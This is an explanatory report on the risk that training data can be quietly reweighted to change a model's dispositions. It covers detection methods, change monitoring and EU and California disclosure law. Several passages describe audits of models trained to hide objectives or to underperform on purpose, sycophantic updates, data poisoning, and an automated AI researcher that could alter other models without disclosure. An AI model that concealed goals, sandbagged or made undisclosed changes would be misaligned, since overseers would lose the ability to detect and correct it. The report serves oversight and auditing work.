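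An AI system that does research could also make undisclosed changes. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including privacy violations. It improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten without degrading measured capabilities. Anthropic assigned this work, and its aims were good. A system with the same access and different aims could probably shift dispositions in other directions, and the people supervising it might not notice.

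### Why ordinary checks can miss a change

Capability tests are a weak safeguard, since the loss-trained and quality-trained models had such similar task scores. Behavioural tests are better but cover only what someone thought to measure. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations can miss unexpected shifts between versions of a model. Asking the model about its values may not help either, since conflicting examples in 2% of the fine-tuning data changed the behaviour of Baines and colleagues' model but hardly changed its answers about its values.

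Reading the training data has a different weakness, which is that a reviewer, human or language model, usually looks at a few examples one at a time. In the example above, a reviewer who saw only the selected data would find ordinary refusals and could not tell that their share had been 10% in the original pool rather than the 14.7% in the selected data. Someone with access to both the pool and the selected data could detect the difference by labelling about 500 examples from each. If the developer had changed the weights and kept all the examples, the reviewer would also need the file that records the weights.

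*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, Aden-Ali and colleagues) argues that a dataset's effects may not be visible in its individual examples, and cites emergent misalignment and subliminal learning as cases. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

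### What behaviour can reveal

Audits of deliberately altered models have had mixed results. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer. Some teams failed after tens of hours of work. In another exercise, auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming and on which tasks. They classified only one of the five correctly, even though they knew that something might be hidden.

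Another approach is to estimate the training mix from text the model generates. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, give a model neutral prompts, sort its output into domains with a classifier, and correct for the classifier's known errors. Suppose that the classifier labels 90% of code as code, but also mislabels 20% of prose as code. If it labels 34% of the model's output as code, the true share x satisfies

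0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.34

so x is 20%. The researchers solve the same kind of problem for many domains at once. They assume that the model's code resembles the code it trained on, and likewise for the other domains.

With six broad domains, such as code and web text, the estimates overlapped with the published pretraining mixes by 79% to 95%. The overlap fell to between 62% and 66% with 17 domains, and to 30% with 87 programming languages. Doubling a 2.5% slice changes the mix by only 2.4 points, less than the error in even the best of these estimates. Conversations that admit ignorance are also much harder to recognise as a domain than code.

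Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also contain clues about the data they were trained on. A common type is built by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of characters or fragments, and *Data Mixture Inference* shows that the order of the merges reveals the mix of languages and subjects in that data.

That 2024 paper estimates that 48% of the text used to train Llama 3's tokenizer was not in English. But developers normally fix the tokenizer before they train the model, so the tokenizer contains no trace of later reweighting.

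### Comparing versions

Outsiders can detect that a model has changed much more easily than they can find out how it changed. Chauvin and colleagues prompt a model with the single letter "x", have it generate one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the test compares averages over many requests from two periods. It then shuffles the readings between the periods to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference.

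The test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints (points of access to a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details.

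The method needs log-probabilities, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the output tokens. It searches for prompts where a tiny change in the model greatly alters the output, then monitors the answers to those prompts.

Neither method can distinguish a change in dispositions from a change in hardware or software. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that the configuration behind an endpoint can keep changing even when the provider considers the model unchanged. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate but not evidence of manipulation. Monitoring also wouldn't help detect reweighting done before a model's first release, because there would be no earlier version to compare against.

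To find out what changed, an outsider can give both versions the same prompts and ask a language model to describe how their answers differ. Kempf and colleagues found that an improved form of this approach did about as well as a method that uses the models' internal features, and usually described more general differences in behaviour. This is encouraging for outsiders, who can often see only the answers.

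Kocher and colleagues' method, Diff Mining, needs both models' scores for every possible next token. It runs the models on about 1,000 pieces of ordinary text and lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position. Tokens that appear on many lists give clues to the training. For the model with 52 false beliefs, these tokens included "chocolate", because one belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, even though further training had taught the model to hide its beliefs.

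Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would have to work out what it meant. The method also worked when unrelated text outnumbered the fine-tuning text by two to one, but a 2.5% slice of the training data is outnumbered by 39 to one. A greater tendency to flatter or refuse may also not have words as distinctive as "chocolate".

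### Access to weights and data

Access to the weights helps most when the training was narrow. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned to do things such as believe false facts or give bad advice. They compared each model's activations with the original's on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. An AI agent given these comparisons identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the two models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges.

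Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agents generally failed. Broad chatbot training left little or no trace. Reweighting a few percent of a varied dataset is closer to broad chatbot training than to narrow fine-tuning, so this method would probably miss it.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions of the fine-tuning data from the model's weights. The method creates a series of models between the original and the fine-tuned one, then measures how strongly examples of each category would pull the model towards the final weights. The average error per category was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, two small and old models. Both errors are lower than the 15.4 points from guessing equal shares, but too large to detect a shift from 2.5% to 4.9%. The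 method also requires samples from the same sources as the training data.

Full access to the data, weights and training code would allow much stronger checks. Outsiders could trace OLMo 2's loss of refusals to particular preference pairs because Ai2 had published all three. For companies that keep them private, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed that a developer prove to a verifier which data produced a model. The proposed checks include fixing the random seed in advance and testing whether the model briefly overfits to the data it has just seen. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the developer would still have to show the verifier confidential data, weights and code.

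*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a cryptographic record of the training run that lets the developer add entries but not alter old ones. A verifier could use it to check whether the developer trained on a particular example or left it out. Checking for omissions requires access to the training data as well as the model. Neither check would detect reweighting that makes an example count double, because the example is in the training data whether it counts once or twice. The verifier would also need to know how much each example counted, and would then have to test what difference that made.

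### How serious is the risk?

Small reweightings often do very little, so someone who tried one secretly might achieve nothing. In the experiments described earlier, doubling 2.5% of the data had no reliable effect on abstention or refusals. Zeng and colleagues saw larger shifts, but only after discarding most of the data pool. Rewriting responses works better, but it leaves new text that a reviewer might find.

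Anyone who can change the training data may also have easier options. Editing a system prompt, as in the Grok incidents, takes minutes and requires no retraining. But users can sometimes extract a system prompt, and the developer can reverse the edit as soon as someone notices it. A disposition learned in training stays in the weights, including any copies that other people download and build on. Reweighting is therefore more plausible when someone wants a lasting change than when they want a quick or dramatic one.

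A more basic objection is that every choice of data steers the model. Even Zeng and colleagues' random selection came from a pool that someone had assembled, and the model trained on it refused 9.6% of harmless requests. There is no neutral dataset to compare the others with, so it would be unreasonable to call every unreported choice a manipulation. The objection is weaker once a developer has measured a shift in refusals or flattery, because the developer then knows something about the model that its users do not, whether or not anyone intended the change.

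## What to record and disclose

Suppose a developer repeats 2% of its fine-tuning conversations to make a chatbot refuse less often, and its own tests confirm that the change worked. None of the EU or California disclosure rules examined here clearly requires the developer to tell users about the change, although EU regulators could find out if they asked the right question.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must publish under the EU's AI Act. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of an EU code of practice, is mainly for regulators. California's *Civil Code section 3111*, part of AB 2013, requires another public summary.

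| Rule | Who discloses | To whom | Repetition or weights covered? | Purpose covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Every provider of a general-purpose model, including open ones | The public | No | No |
| EU documentation form | Companies that follow the code, with an exemption for many open models | Regulators on request, and partly businesses that build on the model | Probably, under data selection | Probably, under reasons for design choices |
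| California's AB 2013 | Developers who offer generative AI to Californians | The public | Possibly, in general terms | Possibly, in general terms |

### The EU's public summary

The EU summary covers every stage of training, so it covers the repeated conversations too. But the provider only has to place the total amount of text in one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so repeating 2% of the data would rarely change a model's range. The European Commission does not require the exact mix of sources, and the summary's section on removing illegal content excludes "data selection practices". To protect trade secrets, the Commission left out details of how companies curate data and train models.

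A provider must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of its public data of the same type, such as text. If the repeated 2% were a whole public dataset, doubling it would raise its share to 3.9%, exceeding the threshold if copies count towards its size. Providers measure size after processing, but the notice doesn't mention copies. If the conversations were part of a larger dataset, they would not count as a separate one. Either way, a dataset's name would not explain why the developer repeated the data.

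Rewriting responses could be slightly more visible in disclosures, because providers must report whether they trained on AI-generated data and which models produced it. Many developers use such data, so this disclosure would not be unusual.

Providers must update the summary when further training on additional data changes its content. Repeating old conversations adds no new data, so it does not trigger an update. One summary can cover several versions of a model if its content is the same for all. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies its description of the data to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Two releases with different refusal rates could therefore share a summary without breaking these requirements.

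### What EU regulators can request

Companies can follow the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a documentation form. Developers use it to describe how they obtained and selected their data, in a recommended 300 words, and how and why they made their key design choices in training, in a recommended 200 words.

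An honest description of data selection should mention the repeated conversations, and the reasons given for it should include refusals. However, a developer could easily leave a 2% change out of such a short summary of a whole model's training, especially if it didn't consider the change a key choice. The reported size of the training data is unlikely to reveal the change either, because developers give it to the EU's AI Office to two significant figures. In a total of 15 trillion tokens, a few thousand extra conversations would be lost in rounding, and multiplying their loss instead of copying them would not change the total.

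The AI Office can get this information only by requesting it, and must state the request's legal basis and purpose and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Businesses that build on the model get a general description of data processing without asking, but not the rows on selection and reasons. They can request further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and should normally receive it within 14 days. A business that depends on the model refusing consistently could reasonably use this right to ask whether its refusals have changed.

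Developers must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after releasing the model, so an investigator could compare the versions from before and after a change in behaviour. The exemption for open models does not apply to those that pose systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models with the potential for large-scale harm.

Companies that follow the code and develop such models promise to give the AI Office a fuller report. It covers the model's propensities, which include what this literature calls dispositions, along with the principles the model should follow and the topics it should refuse. If a deliberate change to the model materially undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable, the company must update the report before releasing the change. This requirement comes closest to covering a deliberate shift in behaviour. An update might be required if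 the model refuses far fewer weapons questions, but probably not if it becomes slightly more flattering.

The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests included additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

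The evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They are unlikely to find a small reweighting by reading general descriptions. It would work better to ask the company directly whether it gave any examples more or less weight to change the model's behaviour. The AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, which could help if an employee knows that the company's answer is false.

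### California's public summary

Since January 2026, California's law has required developers who offer generative AI to the public in the state, whether free or paid, to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. One of the summary's 12 topics is whether the developer did any "cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets", and for what purpose. The EU's public summary has no similar question about purpose.

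Whether a developer has to report reweighting could depend on the method. Including 1,280 conversations in the dataset twice arguably modifies the dataset. Doubling their loss has nearly the same effect at this weight but leaves the dataset unchanged, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to report doing so.

Even if the law covers both, a developer might comply by writing that it processed its data to make the system safer and more helpful. The law firm Crowell & Moring's guide *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law doesn't define "high-level". Legislators chose the "high-level" wording over an earlier requirement to describe each dataset.

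California's law requires developers to post documentation again before each substantial modification. This includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes a system's function or performance, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A large fall in refusals would plausibly count as a material change, but it is unclear whether a shift of a few percentage points would. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

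AB 2013 may not survive in its current form, because xAI is challenging it in court, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The judge criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and Popular AI reported no decision as of 28 November.

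Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling in the appeal could nullify other disclosure requirements, including future ones. Legislators who want such laws to require disclosure of sampling weights would be wise to read the decision first.

### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their first California disclosures general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* groups its sources into public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It describes OpenAI's systems together, so it is of little use for finding a change in one of them.

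OpenAI's accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the goblin habit were much more informative about behaviour, but OpenAI wrote them only after the changes had reached users. Both cases also show a gap in rules about training data, because a change to the rewards need not alter any dataset that a public summary would list.

OLMo 3's developers publish far more than these laws require, including how often they repeat documents. Baines and colleagues used the public OLMo 3 data in their midtraining experiments. They did not have access to leading companies' methods, and warn that their experiments may not match them.

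OLMo 2's training data was public, but outsiders still had to rank the preference pairs and repeat the training to find out which pairs had weakened refusals. A useful disclosure should therefore include measured changes in behaviour as well as data weights.

### A sample change record

Developers could fill many of these gaps by keeping a short record of each change. The record below follows a proposed format, and its details are invented. In it, a developer repeats 2% of the fine-tuning conversations so that a chatbot admits ignorance more often.

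| Entry | Sample record | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Target trait | Declining to guess, measured on 1,000 unanswerable questions | Public, auditors and regulators |
| Reason | Users reported confident answers about products that don't exist | Public, auditors and regulators |
| Stage and operation | Supervised fine-tuning; repetition with no change to the text | Public, auditors and regulators |
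| Selection method | Influence on 300 target answers, calculated on the previous model; staff read 200 of the chosen conversations | Auditors and regulators |
| Share and multiplier | 1,280 of 64,000 conversations, used twice; from 2.0% to 3.9% of conversations and from 0.4% to 0.8% of response tokens | Auditors and regulators |
| Files | Fingerprints of the dataset, the list of chosen conversations and the training settings | Auditors and regulators; only auditors would see the list itself |
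| Random control | 1,280 random conversations, also used twice; five pairs of training runs | Auditors and regulators |
| Result | Declined 47% of unanswerable questions, compared with 41% for the control; margin of error 3 points | Public, auditors and regulators |
| Side effects | Declined 14% of answerable questions, compared with 11%; no detectable change in flattery or refusals of harmless requests | Public, auditors and regulators |
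| Not tested | Long tasks with tools; languages other than English | Public, auditors and regulators |
| After preference tuning | Difference from control on unanswerable questions fell from 6 points to 4 | Public, auditors and regulators |
| Approver | Head of model behaviour, who did not propose the change; name and date | Auditors and regulators |
| Who was told | Business customers two weeks before release; the public in the release notes; the AI Office on request | Public, auditors and regulators |

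The developer should record the share in both examples and tokens, because responses in these conversations average 60 tokens, compared with 300 in the rest. The developer should also record how it counted the tokens. Baines and colleagues describe their conflicting data as 164 of 8,192 examples, but give its size as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. The two token figures may cover different things, but a reader can't tell which one to compare with another experiment.

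A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from its contents. Changing even one weight in the file changes the code. If the developer gives the codes to an auditor before release, the developer can't later substitute another file without the auditor noticing. The codes don't prove that the developer trained on those files. An auditor could check this by repeating the fine-tuning with the recorded files and comparing the resulting model's behaviour with the original's. An evaluator who can only question the finished chatbot could not run this check.

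Developers should also keep records of failed changes. Given Luo and colleagues' results with doubling, many honest records would show no clear effect. Matlin and colleagues recommend logging the hypothesis, the checkpoint, the method used to estimate influence and the outcome, so that other researchers can learn from negative results. They also recommend setting limits on side effects in advance, so that developers can't use a gain on one measure to excuse an unacceptable loss on another. In the sample, the developer should have decided before training whether declining 3% more of the answerable questions would be acceptable.

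Developers need a threshold for what to record, since they may adjust hundreds of data weights for ordinary reasons such as removing duplicate pages. A reasonable rule would require a record whenever someone intends to change a disposition, or whenever tests show that a data choice has changed one by more than the noise between runs. The second condition would cover accidental changes, which developers could look for with Zeng and colleagues' drift audit. Someone other than the person who proposed a change should approve it, so that no employee can make one alone.

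### Trade secrets

xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what data to collect, Popular AI reports. California's lawyers reply that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. They argue that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where biases might come from.

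xAI's concern is a good reason to keep the selection method and exact weights out of public notices, since a rival could copy a successful recipe. It is a much weaker reason to hide the effect on behaviour. Rivals can already measure how often a public chatbot refuses or admits ignorance by asking it questions. For the sample change, a public notice could simply report that the company adjusted its training data to reduce guessing, and that the chatbot now also declines some questions it could have answered.

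A legal requirement to state why a company reweighted its data might be harder to defend than one to report test results. California describes its summaries as factual information about a product, and a company could argue that its motives don't fall into that category. At the hearing, one judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Companies could publish their reasons voluntarily, and large customers could require disclosure by contract.

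Disclosing training recipes to regulators confidentially still risks theft. The AI Act requires recipients to protect trade secrets, but a regulator holding many companies' recipes would be an attractive target. Under the sample record, regulators therefore receive the fingerprints, and auditors can inspect the list of conversations at the company.

Secrecy also harms people outside the company. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a court brief in which researchers argue that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. They warn that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and illegal material, among other problems. A list of sources could help with those problems but wouldn't show whether any of the data had been reweighted.

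### Cost

Filling in the record should take a few hours at most, but the controlled comparison could be expensive because its five pairs require ten training runs. That may be affordable for fine-tuning on 64,000 conversations, but ten full runs like those in *Alignment Pretraining* would take about 200,000 GPU-hours, even though those models were small by commercial standards.

Requiring a comparison with a random control for every pretraining change would be unreasonable. The developer could run the comparison on a smaller model or in a short final stage of training, then record that it did not test the full-sized model this way. It may also enter "None" for the random control if it explains why and makes no claim about what caused the model's behaviour. Users could still learn what changed from before-and-after tests of the finished model.

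Requirements should also depend on the size of the developer and the possible harm. A small company that makes its recipe chatbot more cheerful needs less evidence than a large one that weakens refusals on dangerous chemistry. Under the European Commission's template, small companies already have to list fewer of the websites they collected data from.

### Help to attackers

Matlin and colleagues warn that maps of which sources shaped a model's abilities could guide data poisoning as well as safety audits. A public list of the 1,280 conversations that most affect refusals would show an attacker what kind of text to plant. This is a strong reason to restrict the list to auditors, but not to hide that refusals changed.

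Keeping the list private would slow some attackers but not stop them. They could rank examples on an open model, since rankings partly transfer between models. An attacker who can rewrite fine-tuning responses may not need a ranking, because rewriting random responses worked well in Luo and colleagues' test.

A public notice that a chatbot refuses less might also attract people who want to misuse it. The developer could withhold details of a dangerous weakness from the public until it has fixed the problem, as software companies often do with security flaws, but inform auditors and regulators immediately. The delay needs an end date, or the company could use it to never disclose the weakness.

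If the company requires a record before every release, someone who secretly changes the data must omit the record or falsify it. Auditors could look for both by comparing the records with the training settings, and employees who noticed a mismatch would have specific evidence to report.
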